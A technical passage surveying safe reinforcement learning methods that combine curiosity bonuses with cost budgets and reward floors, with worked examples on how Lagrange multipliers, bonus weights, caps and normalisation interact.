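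The quality of exploration in the first stage also matters. Yang and Spaan used the same scheme to compare guides on two Safety Gym tasks. With the unconstrained explorer as guide, the student learned quickly but was hardly safer than one learning from scratch. They had switched off this guide's takeovers because the guide was unsafe. The SAC-Lagrangian guide, which explored little, kept the student safe, but the student learned the task less well than with no guide. With the CEM guide, the student learned quickly and stayed safe.

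These results don't show that the whole process was safe. Yang, Simão and colleagues trained the guide in a controlled setting where violations were allowed, and didn't count its violations or training steps. This kind of two-stage training moves the dangerous part into a simulator or laboratory, which helps only if the designer has one that reproduces the real costs.

### Enlarging the set of policies known to be safe

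If the first stage takes place in the real world, the agent must stay within budget from its first episode, so it has to start with a policy known to be safe and extend its knowledge from there. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an agent needs a bonus because an agent that explores only for reward may never enlarge the set of policies it knows to be safe, and the best policy may lie outside that set.

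An example shows how this can happen. A robot with a budget of 25 has three routes:

| Route | Task reward | Worst plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dry path | 4 | 10 |
| Path with a short icy stretch | 2 | 15 |
| Lake, all ice | 10 | 60 |

Crossing the lake really costs only 20, but the robot has to rule the lake out because it doesn't know how slippery ice is. If it seeks reward, it takes the dry path every time and learns nothing about ice. Optimism about unknown rewards doesn't help, because the robot already knows that the icy path pays only 2. If the robot seeks uncertainty instead, it takes the icy path, learns that the ice grips well, and lowers its worst plausible cost for the lake below 25. It can then cross the lake and earn 10.

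The example depends on the robot having to commit to one route, as it must under ActSafe's deterministic policies. A robot that could randomise might cross the lake in 30% of episodes and take the dry path in the rest. Its worst plausible expected cost would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and it would learn about the ice by crossing it. The trap is therefore most serious when the robot can't randomise or when the known safe policy already uses most of the budget.

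ActSafe learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and tracks how uncertain each prediction is. For a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty, among those whose worst plausible cost is within budget. It then optimises task reward under the same cost limit. For idealised models, As and colleagues proved that every episode stays within the expected cost budget with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best the agent could have reached by expanding step by step from its starting set. The proof assumes a known safe starting policy and smooth dynamics. It requires a number of exploration episodes that grows at least as the sixth power of episode length, so it offers little guidance on how long to explore in practice.

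The version of ActSafe for camera images replaces the idealised model with several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the cost. It needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps, out of 5 million, during which violations don't count. After the warm-up, it broke the limit much less often on Safety Gym tasks than the methods it was compared with, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. As and colleagues also found that ActSafe did substantially better on three tasks with rare rewards than a version that explored only for task reward.

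One ActSafe experiment comes close to a direct comparison of the first two views. A cart had to swing up a pole, with reward only for success, a penalty for large actions and a limit on how far the cart could move. One agent followed ActSafe's two stages, and another added the same kind of uncertainty to its task reward as a bonus. Both found useful policies, but the two-stage agent did better. Agents without an uncertainty bonus did not find useful policies. This is some evidence for separating the stages, though it comes from a single task and one way of scaling the bonus.

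### The price of safety in samples

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, exploring under a safety limit doesn't take much longer, although the limit restricts where the agent can collect data. Its algorithms explore without any reward and, with high probability, keep every episode's expected cost within budget. Afterwards they can compute a near-optimal safe policy for any reward, including under a new safety constraint, without collecting more data. The number of episodes needed matches or improves on the best earlier results for exploration without a safety limit, up to constant factors.

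The SWEET method keeps an upper bound on the error in its estimates for each policy. It first runs a known safe policy with occasional random actions until it has enough data to confirm that the policy's cost is comfortably below budget. It then runs the policy with the largest error bound among those whose estimated cost plus error bound fits within a slightly reduced budget. Exploration ends when this largest error bound is below a threshold.

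The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent knows a baseline policy whose cost is below the budget by a known amount, the safety slack.
- Every constraint, including any new one that arrives later, leaves some minimum slack for the safest policy.
- The error bound is concave, meaning that a random mixture of two policies has at least the corresponding average of their error bounds.

Huang and colleagues constructed suitable error bounds for problems with few states and for larger problems with low-rank dynamics, but robots with cameras don't fit either case directly.

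The corridor robot shows why the safety budget can slow exploration so little. Suppose the robot knows the slow corridor, which has a cost of 10, and wants to explore the fast one, which has a cost of 40. If it chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, its expected cost stays at 25 and it takes the fast corridor in half of its episodes. It collects data there at half the unconstrained rate, so it needs about twice as many episodes for any target accuracy. This factor grows as the slack shrinks. If the slow corridor had a cost of 24, the robot could take the fast one in only one episode out of 16.

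### Effort spent on irrelevant states

The theorem compares safe exploration with unrestricted exploration of everything, but it doesn't show that exploring everything is a sensible way to prepare for one task. If a building has 100 rooms and the task involves five, an agent that divides its time evenly spends 95% of the first stage in rooms it will never need, and incurs safety costs there. Using two stages keeps novelty and task reward from competing within an episode, but 1,000 exploratory episodes with a budget of 25 per episode may still add up to a cost of 25,000.

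Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make this objection to ActSafe, which As also co-wrote. They argue that learning a separate exploring policy wastes computation and exploration, and that the agent may perform arbitrarily badly at the task while it explores. Their alternative, SOOPER, combines task reward and a multiple of model uncertainty in a single objective. This is the same kind of reward as in the first view, but SOOPER enforces the budget with a known safe policy instead of a multiplier.

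Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy to the end of the episode. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 12, the agent may take an action whose estimated future cost is 9, but not one where it is 14. The agent plans in a learned model where a takeover ends the episode. When that happens, it receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would still earn. The agent therefore earns more reward by avoiding takeovers whenever it can do better than the safe policy.

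Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also bounded its regret, the total shortfall in task reward over training. For sufficiently regular dynamics, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. ActSafe's theorem covers task reward only for the final policy.

In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the safe policy, SOOPER met the constraint throughout and matched or beat every other method that did so. It also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the initial safe policy and stayed within the limit throughout. But the main comparisons didn't include ActSafe, so they don't measure how much effort a separate exploration stage wastes.

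Another of their experiments shows more directly that knowing roughly where the reward is can save a lot of exploration. They halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. Agents that started with a policy trained on the larger goal learned the new task, but agents that started from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on.

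The objection is weaker when rewards are so rare that the agent can't tell which states are relevant, as in ActSafe's pole task. It also weakens as more tasks share the same first stage. Yang, Simão and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their count because a designer can reuse the guide, and each task's share of that training does become small over many tasks. For a single task, the comparison should count the whole first stage.

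## Third view: hold the bonus to a constraint of its own

Adding a bonus to the reward requires choosing a bonus weight β, and exploring in a separate stage requires choosing when to stop. Designers usually make both choices by trial and error. In the third view, the designer instead sets a minimum task reward in advance, and the agent may seek novelty as long as it earns that much. A second multiplier then sets the weight of the bonus, much as λ sets the weight of the cost.

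The main argument for constraining the bonus is that hand-set weights transfer badly between tasks. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried five weights for the RND bonus on each of six Atari games, and no weight worked well in all six. Making the bonus about as large as the game's own reward greatly improved the score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. They also argue that the best weight changes during a run, because an agent needs novelty less once it has found some reward.

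### Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization

Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from the problem

maximise J_r(π) + βJ_b(π) subject to J_r(π) = J_r*,

where J_r* is the most task reward any policy can earn. Taken literally, this leaves the bonus almost nothing to do, since it can only break ties between policies that are already optimal for the task. But nobody knows J_r* during training, so EIPO uses the reward of a second policy instead, which it trains alongside on task reward alone. As long as this task-only policy earns nothing, the curious policy can also earn nothing and still meet the constraint.

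If μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on this constraint, the curious policy maximises

J_r + βJ_b + μ(J_r − J_r(task-only)).

The task-only policy's reward doesn't depend on what the curious policy does, so each step effectively pays (1 + μ)r + βb. Dividing by 1 + μ doesn't change which policy is best, and it gives an effective bonus weight of β/(1 + μ). With β = 1, this weight is 1 at μ = 0, a half at μ = 1 and a tenth at μ = 9. The multiplier follows

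μ ← max(0, μ − η(J_r(curious) − J_r(task-only))),

so it rises when curiosity is costing task reward and falls when the curious policy is ahead.

Suppose the corridor robot has no cost budget and can enter the dead end, whose weighted bonus of 12 never fades. The task-only policy uses the fast corridor and earns 10. The curious policy goes to the dead end and earns no task reward, so μ rises. Once μ passes 0.2, the fast corridor's value of 10 × (1 + μ) exceeds 12, and the curious policy switches to it.

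Training two policies would normally take twice as much data. In EIPO, only one policy acts at a time and both learn from what it collects:

1. The task-only policy acts, and the curious policy learns from the data until the combined objective stops rising.
2. The program updates μ.
3. The curious policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from the data until the same objective stops falling.

The objective falls in the third step because it subtracts μ times the task-only policy's reward. This step also lets the task-only policy learn from rewards that only a curious agent would have found, which raises the standard for the curious policy. In both stages, the acting policy keeps training on its own objective. The method relies on the two policies staying similar, since each learns from actions the other chose. Switching after every update worked worse, and Chen and colleagues suspect it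 left each policy undertrained.

### Results on Atari games

The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per method and game. Chen and colleagues measured how often a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game. RND with a fixed weight beat training on task reward alone with probability 0.49, so on average the bonus didn't help. EIPO with the same bonus did so with probability 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). Its probability of beating RND with a steadily decaying weight was 0.59.

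Results on individual games show where the improvement came from. EIPO rescales the task reward by a running measure of its spread, but the plain RND agent doesn't, so the table includes RND with the same rescaling.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled reward | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
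| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

In James Bond, rescaling alone recovers nearly all the performance that RND lost, and the constraint adds comparatively little. In Star Gunner, most of the improvement comes from the constraint. In Gopher, EIPO scores below the agent with no bonus.

EIPO also loses some of the benefit of curiosity in games where curiosity helps. On the 30 games where RND beat the task-only agent, RND's median score was 1.22 times that agent's score, and EIPO's was 1.13 times. EIPO had the higher mean, but a few games with enormous ratios dominate the means, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

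The multiplier μ rose over time in most games, an effect that a decaying bonus weight would imitate. But μ fell in some games, and in Carnival it dropped late in training, just as the score jumped. This supports adjusting the weight during training rather than setting a schedule in advance.

Results were less consistent with a bonus based on errors in predicting the next state. In the game Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so this bonus rewarded dying. EIPO reduced the damage there but did poorly in Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. It can't do so because β/(1 + μ) gets small but never reaches zero.

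The task-only policy is also a weak standard when task reward is rare. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) replaced it with a policy trained only on the extra reward. They tested this method, HEPO, on 29 simulated robot tasks with hand-designed helper rewards. EIPO beat training on task reward alone but not training on the helper reward alone, which HEPO beat with a probability of 62%. HEPO also outperformed EIPO on Montezuma's Revenge with an RND bonus. Lee and colleagues report that the multiplier's gradient tends to explode in practice, so they update the multiplier with the median of the last eight estimates.

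### Constrained Intrinsic Motivation

A simpler approach needs only one policy, because it derives the standard from the agent's own record. Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022), in *CIM*, introduced Constrained Intrinsic Motivation, which solves

maximise J_b(π) subject to J_r(π) ≥ R,

where R is a floor on task reward. The Lagrangian is J_b + μ(J_r − R). Dividing by μ turns the part that depends on the policy into J_r + J_b/μ, so the effective bonus weight is 1/μ. The method caps this weight at 1.

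In the 2022 version, R is twice the agent's return at the previous update. Before the agent finds any reward, the return and the floor are both zero, μ stays at its initial value of 1 and the bonus has full weight. After that, μ rises at every update unless the return has more than doubled since the last one. Suppose the return levels off at 0.5. The floor is then 1, and with the default step size of 1, μ rises by 0.5 per update. The bonus weight is 1/6 after ten updates and 1/51 after a hundred. The agent can never meet this floor for long, so the rule is really a decay schedule that begins when the agent first earns reward and runs faster the more it earns. (The text of the paper describes μ as falling, but its update rule and plots show that 1/μ falls.)

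Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead set R to the best return of any earlier policy. μ stays constant while the agent matches this record, rises when its return drops below the record, and falls when it sets a new one. However, measured returns are noisy, so the record is likely to be a lucky measurement. If returns fluctuate evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, R ends up near 0.6 and μ still rises slowly.

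The 2022 experiments used five simulated control tasks that gave reward only for success. The bonus counted novelty only in quantities relevant to the task, such as forward position and speed for a robot that had to run forwards. The full method beat four existing bonuses on all five tasks, and removing the multiplier made it worse. Zheng and colleagues also added the multiplier to the existing bonuses. This helped when the bonus already led the agent to some reward, but it didn't help a prediction-error bonus on a task with a four-legged robot, because the agent explored too poorly for the multiplier to take effect.

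In 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared their adaptive weight with a fixed weight of 1 on four tasks with rare rewards. The adaptive weight gave average rewards between 0.97 and 1, and the fixed weight between 0.01 and 0.74. However, an untuned fixed weight is a weak baseline. The comparison on two maze tasks was fairer because it also included linearly and exponentially decaying weights. The adaptive weight did best there too, most clearly in the simpler maze. In that maze, agents with a fixed or linearly decaying weight occasionally reached the target early in training, but the bonus then drew them away from it.

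### Adding a cost budget

These constraints all protect task reward, and none limits safety cost. EIPO counteracts a bonus for dying only because dying loses points. To match the task reward of its task-only policy, the corridor robot must take the fast corridor every time, at a safety cost of 40.

A designer who wants both kinds of protection can combine them:

maximise J_r + βJ_b subject to J_r ≥ R and J_c ≤ d.

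The usual Lagrangian for several constraints, as in the power-grid benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026), has one multiplier for each. With μ for task reward and λ for cost, the objective becomes

J_r + βJ_b + μ(J_r − R) − λ(J_c − d),

and each step pays (1 + μ)r + βb − λc. The bonus now has two effective weights:

- Relative to task reward, its weight is β/(1 + μ).
- Relative to safety cost, its weight is β/λ, so one unit of bonus makes up for β/λ units of cost.

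The penalty per unit of cost, measured in task reward, is λ/(1 + μ). Raising μ to restrain the bonus therefore also weakens this penalty, unless λ rises too. Without a bonus, the fast and slow corridors tie when λ = 0.2(1 + μ), so doubling 1 + μ doubles the λ needed to meet the budget.

The floor lets the designer decide how much task reward to give up for curiosity. If the robot can choose between the two corridors and the dead end, with a cost budget of 25 and a task-reward floor of 5, the best policy takes the slow corridor in 50% of episodes, the fast one in 30% and the dead end in 20%. Its average task reward is 5 and its average cost is 25, so it meets both limits exactly. The multipliers for this policy are μ = 0.2 and λ = 0.24, which give all three routes the same value of 2.4. When the bonus was part of the reward and the only constraint was the cost budget, the same robot earned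 a task reward of just 2.

### When the floor and the budget conflict

Suppose the designer sets the floor at 8. Without the bonus, the robot has to take the fast corridor in two-thirds of its episodes to earn 8, at an average cost of 30, but the budget of 25 allows the fast corridor in only half. No policy satisfies both constraints, so the two multipliers cannot converge.

When λ is below 0.2(1 + μ), the robot goes fast and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. When λ is above that threshold, the robot goes slow and misses the floor, so μ rises and raises the threshold. With a step size of 0.005 for both, μ is about 48 and λ about 10 after 10,000 updates, and both are still growing.

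The robot's average behaviour can look stable throughout, because it depends on the ratio λ/(1 + μ), which stays near 0.2. The robot goes fast in 51% of episodes, earns 7.04 and incurs a cost of 25.2. This compromise, and therefore how unsafe the robot is, depends on the step sizes, which designers usually choose for stability. If the step size for λ is a hundredth of that for μ, the robot goes fast in 63% of episodes and its average cost is 29.

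The conflict also suppresses curiosity, because at μ = 48 the effective bonus weight is β/49. The agent now has little incentive to look for an undiscovered third corridor, even though one with a reward of 9 and a cost of 20 would satisfy both constraints.

Capping the multipliers or penalising large values stops their growth but doesn't resolve the conflict. For a fixed policy with average cost c, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the multiplier's objective as λ(d − c), which training minimises over λ. If c stays above the budget d, a larger λ always lowers the objective, so no finite value is best. A quadratic penalty on λ makes the best value finite, but the policy still exceeds the budget.

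Two changes would help more. One is to give the budget priority by pricing cost after dividing by 1 + μ, so that each step pays

r + βb/(1 + μ) − κc,

and a dual update adjusts κ using cost alone. In the example, κ then moves around 0.2 and the average cost returns to 25. The multiplier μ still grows, but all it can do is shrink the bonus.

The other option is to take the floor from a policy that respects the budget. EIPO's task-only policy would need its own cost constraint. The 2024 version of Constrained Intrinsic Motivation would have to ignore returns from over-budget policies. Otherwise, a single early policy that always went fast would set the floor at 10, when no permitted policy earns more than 7. The 2022 version's floor is unreachable by design, so adding a cost multiplier to its undivided Lagrangian creates a conflict under any budget that binds. With equal step sizes, the corridor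 robot would stay about 1.5 units over budget indefinitely.

### The nearest test

No published experiment appears to train an agent with a curiosity bonus under both a reward floor and a cost budget. Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*. They trained a four-legged robot to reach a target behind a box in several ways, or skills, and rewarded each skill for differing from the one most similar to it.

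Each skill had to meet three floors, set as fractions of what an expert policy earned: 90% for reaching the target, 80% for a regulariser and 70% for style. The regulariser is the nearest thing to a safety cost. It penalises strong torques, tilting and contact with anything but the feet. Each floor j has a multiplier m_j that a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1, a technique that *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) also uses. The policy update combines the advantages as

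(1 − max m_j) A_diversity + Σ m_j A_j.

Each floor has a multiplier that approaches 1 when the skill stays below the floor, so one unmet floor is enough to switch off the diversity reward. The multipliers also can't grow without limit. If the robot could never meet any of the floors, all three multipliers would approach 1 and it would train on the plain sum of the three rewards, which is how Cheng and colleagues train the expert. In their set-up, the robot should be able to meet all three floors at once, because the expert does.

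In simulation, lower floors produced more varied skills, as intended, but the constraints affected one another. Enforcing the target and regulariser floors pushed the style reward well above its own floor. The regulariser was the hardest of the three to hold at a chosen level. On the real robot, some skills climbed over the box and others went around it on either side.

The diversity reward encourages skills to differ from each other, whether or not they take the robot anywhere new. The robot didn't need this reward to find the target, since every skill was first trained to near-expert level on the ordinary rewards. The experiment therefore shows that several multipliers can together restrain an extra reward, but not that an agent under such constraints would still explore enough to find a rare reward.

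## How large the bonus can be relative to the multiplier

Setting a minimum for task reward allows the weight of the bonus, β, to be adjusted automatically during training. Most agents with a curiosity bonus have no such minimum, so the designer has to choose β by hand. In a CMDP, that choice depends on the multiplier λ, because the bonus rewards some of the risks that the multiplier penalizes.

Suppose an agent can take either a familiar safe action or a novel risky one. Write Δr, Δb and Δc for the extra task reward, bonus and cost it expects from the risky action, including everything that follows in the same episode. The agent prefers the risky action when

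Δr + βΔb > λΔc.

The two actions tie when λ = (Δr + βΔb)/Δc. For example, if the risky action has 1 unit less task reward, 4 more bonus and 1 more cost than the other action, they tie at λ = 4β − 1, which is 3 at β = 1 and 7 at β = 2. A constraint can therefore outweigh a bonus of any size, as long as λ can rise above the value at which the actions tie.

The agent doesn't know the true Δc and relies on its cost critic. If the critic predicts 0.1 when the extra cost is really 1, the break-even price at β = 1 jumps from 3 to 30. The dual update responds to measured cost, so λ may eventually get there, but at 30 it also overcharges for every risk that the critic estimates correctly. (Some theoretical algorithms go the other way and enlarge the reward bonus on purpose, to offset cautious cost estimates.)

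### The highest price a budget can require

Any policy that stays strictly below the budget limits how high λ ever needs to go. Let J stand for J_r + βJ_b, the return including the weighted bonus, and let V be the highest J that a permitted policy can achieve. Let s be a strictly safe policy, with safety slack d − J_c(s). Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 proof that constrained decision problems have no duality gap. This means that at the right price, λ*, the best value of the Lagrangian equals V:

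V = max over π of [J(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d)].

The maximum is at least as large as the value for s, which is J(s) + λ* × slack. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V − J(s)) / slack.

The optimal multiplier λ is at most (V − J(s)) divided by the safety slack, where V is the best permitted return and J(s) is the safe policy's return. Both returns include the bonus. If a designer calculates V from task reward alone, the bound may be too low, and capping λ there can stop the multiplier from enforcing the budget. Leaving the bonus out of J(s) is less serious because it only makes the bound higher than necessary.

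The bound also shows how much β matters. V can't exceed the best permitted task reward, V_r, plus β times the best permitted total bonus, V_b. So

λ* ≤ (V_r − J_r(s)) / slack + β(V_b − J_b(s)) / slack.

This version of the bound grows linearly with β, and it grows faster when the slack is small. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes Safety Gym tasks in which an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the bonus is at most 1 per step, the budget is 25 and the safe policy incurs no cost, the bonus adds at most 1,000β/25 = 40β to the bound. A count bonus of 1/√n never exceeds 1, but the RND error has no upper limit unless the program clips it.

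### An example with three choices

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice among three options, with a budget of 0.1.

| Choice | Task reward | Cost | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The budget allows B or N in at most one episode out of ten. At price λ, the three choices are worth 1, 2 − λ and 4β − λ. The right price makes A tie with the better of the other two, so

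λ* = max(2, 4β) − 1.

The bound gives the same answer. Choice A is strictly safe, with a return of 1 and a slack of 0.1. Without the bonus, the best permitted policy takes A in nine episodes out of ten and B in the other, for a return of 1.1, so the bound is (1.1 − 1)/0.1 = 1. At β = 1, N replaces B and the return including the bonus is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the bound is (1.3 − 1)/0.1 = 3. The straight-line version gives 5 at β = 1 because it counts the one risky episode in ten twice, once for B and once for N.

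If A were slightly novel too, with a bonus of 1, λ* at β = 1 would be 2 instead of 3, because giving up A would then lose the agent some novelty as well as task reward.

The table shows what happens as β grows, first with λ free to rise and then with a cap of 2.

| β | λ* | Risky choice in the best policy | Task reward | Result with λ capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B | 1.1 | Same |
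| 0.25 | 1 | B | 1.1 | Same |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | N | 0.9 | Same |
| 1 | 3 | N | 0.9 | N every time: task reward 0, cost 1 |
| 2 | 7 | N | 0.9 | N every time: task reward 0, cost 1 |

Above β = 0.5, the agent uses its permitted risk on N instead of B. Task reward drops from 1.1 to 0.9, less than the agent would earn by always choosing A, which carries no risk. The average cost is still exactly 0.1, so a designer who monitors only the constraint would not notice the drop.

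When β is above 0.75, the agent also violates the constraint if λ is capped at 2. At β = 1 and λ = 2, N is worth 2 and A is worth 1, so the agent chooses N in every episode and its cost is ten times the budget. The measured cost would keep raising λ, but the cap prevents this. Raising the cap to exactly 3 wouldn't be enough, because A and N tie there and λ can't rise further to make the agent prefer A.

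In general, the budget goes to the option with the largest gain over the safe choice per unit of cost. If N's cost were only 0.5, its gain per unit would be (4β − 1)/0.5, and it would displace B at β = 0.375 with no change in its bonus.

### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

A high cap on λ has a practical drawback. When λ is large, the cost term makes the gradient large too, and the policy takes big steps that can destabilise learning. Achiam's thesis describes a common remedy, which is to divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

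(J_r − λJ_c) / (1 + λ).

Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. This doesn't change which policy is best, because 1 + λ is positive. At λ = 3 the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and at λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99.

With a curiosity bonus, this holds only if the program divides the bonus as well. Inside the rescaled reward, each step pays (r + βb − λc)/(1 + λ), and N still loses to A once λ exceeds 4β − 1. If the program adds the bonus after the division, each step pays

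(r − λc) / (1 + λ) + βb.

A is now worth 1/(1 + λ), and N is worth 4β − λ/(1 + λ). N's value minus A's is 4β − 1 at every λ, so once β exceeds 0.25, no value of λ makes the agent prefer A.

At β = 0.3, for example, the agent chooses B when λ is below 2/3 and N when λ is above it. It never chooses A, so its cost stays at 1 per episode while λ grows without limit. A bonus with the same weight inside the rescaled reward wouldn't have changed the best policy.

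Multiplying the faulty objective by 1 + λ gives r + β(1 + λ)b − λc, so raising λ also raises the weight of the bonus. A high λ can therefore deter a risky action only if βΔb is smaller than Δc. The mistake is easy to make because PPO implementations often add entropy, another exploration term, to the training loss separately. An agent with three critics avoids it by dividing the entire sum A_r + βA_b − λA_c by 1 + λ.

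### Capping the bonus

Limiting the bonus itself reduces the λ that the budget requires. In his curiosity experiments, Achiam limited the average bonus. The agent earned a bonus for transitions that its model of the environment predicted badly. Whenever the average bonus in a batch was above 1, the program divided the bonus weight by that average, so the average weighted bonus could never exceed a chosen level. This level was 0.001 for four of the simulated control tasks and 0.0001 for the hardest.

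Limiting the average bonus doesn't limit the bonus for a single action. Suppose the chosen level is 1 and the agent picks N in 10% of episodes. The average bonus is 0.4, which is below that level, so the program leaves the weight at 1, and meeting the budget still requires a λ of 3. The rule helps if capping λ at 2 lets N become common, because N's weighted bonus then falls as the agent picks it more often. The agent would settle at choosing N in a third of episodes instead of all of them, but the cost would still be more than three times the budget.

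A cap on each individual bonus is stricter. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and gave it a bonus for unusual answers. The bonus B is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. The total reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB),

where ω is the bonus weight, α scales the raw bonus and κ sets the cap. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, the bonus adds at most half the size of the reward. An answer with a reward of −1 then scores at most −0.5, so novelty can't turn a penalty into a gain. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap because an unrestricted bonus might lead the model to produce surprising but poor answers, or to keep exploring without settling on good ones.

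In a CMDP, this cap would also limit the multiplier. If task rewards are never negative, the return including the bonus is at most 1 + ω/κ times the task return, and therefore

λ* ≤ ((1 + ω/κ)V_r − J_r(s)) / slack.

For the three choices with ω/κ = 0.5, the bound is (1.5 × 1.1 − 1)/0.1 = 6.5, however large the raw bonus becomes, so a designer could set a sufficient cap on λ without knowing anything about the novelty signal.

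N has no task reward, so the cap reduces its bonus to zero. This protects the agent in the example, but in a task with rare rewards almost every step has r = 0, and the cap would remove curiosity where the agent needs it. The cap suits problems where a checker grades every answer. Dai and colleagues also apply the cap to advantages, limiting the bonus to |A|/κ. An advantage can be large on a step with no reward, but before the agent has found any reward, its estimated advantages are close to zero, so the cap keeps the bonus close to zero too.

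Measuring the cap against r − λc instead would have the odd effect of allowing bonuses on unrewarded steps only when those steps are dangerous. On a safe step without reward, r − λc is zero, so the agent would earn no bonus. On a costly step without reward, it is −λc, which allows a bonus of up to ωλc/κ. That bonus is too small to outweigh the penalty λc as long as ω is below κ.

Even with the cap, the bonus helped only when Dai and colleagues reduced its weight, ω, over time. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 48.2% both without a bonus and with a constant ω. It rose to 50.6% when ω stayed high early in training and then dropped abruptly. These experiments had no safety constraint, so they don't measure how much a capped bonus would add to safety cost.

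### Normalising reward and cost

A program can enlarge the cost term to match the bonus instead of shrinking the bonus. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ* also becomes ten times as large, and the designer must multiply the starting value of λ and the step size of the dual update by ten to keep the same training behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced a method that removes this dependence on scale.

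The method, which Achiam's thesis sets out in full, multiplies the cost gradient by

‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖,

so that reward and cost contribute equally to the policy update at λ = 1. At the best constrained policy, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient in the original units. The ratio of their lengths is then λ* itself, and the multiplier can settle at 1. Achiam reports a test on a navigation task with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, the costs and multipliers differed greatly between the three settings. With it, the learning curves were nearly identical.

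A bonus inside the reward should have an effect similar to a change of scale. In the three-choice example, the ratio would be 1 at β = 0 and 3 at β = 1, so λ would settle at 1 in both cases and a cap of 2 would do no harm. However, the experiments changed only the scale of the task reward, while a novelty bonus also changes the direction of the gradient and can vary a lot in size between batches.

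*SafeDojo* (2026) normalises advantages instead of gradients. It trains robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions, using a learned video model to predict outcomes. For each situation, it generates 16 attempts in the video model. It subtracts the mean reward of the 16 from each attempt's reward and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same for cost. The policy update uses the normalised reward minus λ times the normalised cost.

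When reward and cost are normalised separately, λ sets how many standard deviations of reward offset one standard deviation of cost. Under the first view that counted as an error, because λ no longer sets the weight on a unit of cost. Here it has an advantage, since a large bonus can't make the cost term negligible. Take a group of ten choices, nine of them A and one N, with β = 1. The rewards including the bonus are nine 1s and a 4, which gives N a normalised reward of 3. The costs are nine 0s and a 1, so N's normalised cost is also 3. N therefore loses its lead once λ exceeds 1. At β = 100, N's normalised reward would still be 3, so the same λ would be enough.

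The penalty per unit of actual cost now varies between situations, whereas making the best use of a budget requires the same penalty everywhere. In a group where all attempts have nearly the same cost, tiny differences count as much as a collision does in another group. The designer also has to normalise the bonus together with the task reward, because separate normalisation would scale the bonus back up as it faded and keep it at full influence throughout training. Normalisation still doesn't protect the task, because N ranks above B whenever β exceeds 0.5.

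On a simulated benchmark, *SafeDojo*'s robot completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best alternative. When obstacles stood in places not seen in training, both completed about 50%. The results were sensitive to the starting value of λ. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

The short training explains much of this. *SafeDojo* performs only 20 to 100 policy updates, with a step size of 0.05 for λ. If cost is 0.1 below the budget, λ falls by 0.005 per update, or 0.1 over 20 updates, so there is little time to correct a bad initial value. Normalisation narrows the likely range of the right multiplier, but the designer still has to choose a starting value within it.

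### Capping the multiplier

Designers cap λ to keep it from growing out of control, but the caps vary widely. The PCPO preprint capped the multiplier of its comparison method at 2, while Spoor and colleagues let one of theirs reach 100. Any cap above the bound on λ* is high enough. Calculating that bound requires V, which is unknown before training, but an upper limit on V can be used instead. In the three-choice example at β = 1, no policy can earn more than 4, so λ* is at most (4 − 1)/0.1 = 30. This is ten times the true value, but dividing by 1 + λ makes such a high cap easier to tolerate.

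A designer who wants to keep the cap on λ low can limit β instead. With λ capped at 2, β in the example must be below 0.75. If the multiplier stays at its cap during training while cost remains over budget, β may be too high, or there may be no policy that can meet the budget.

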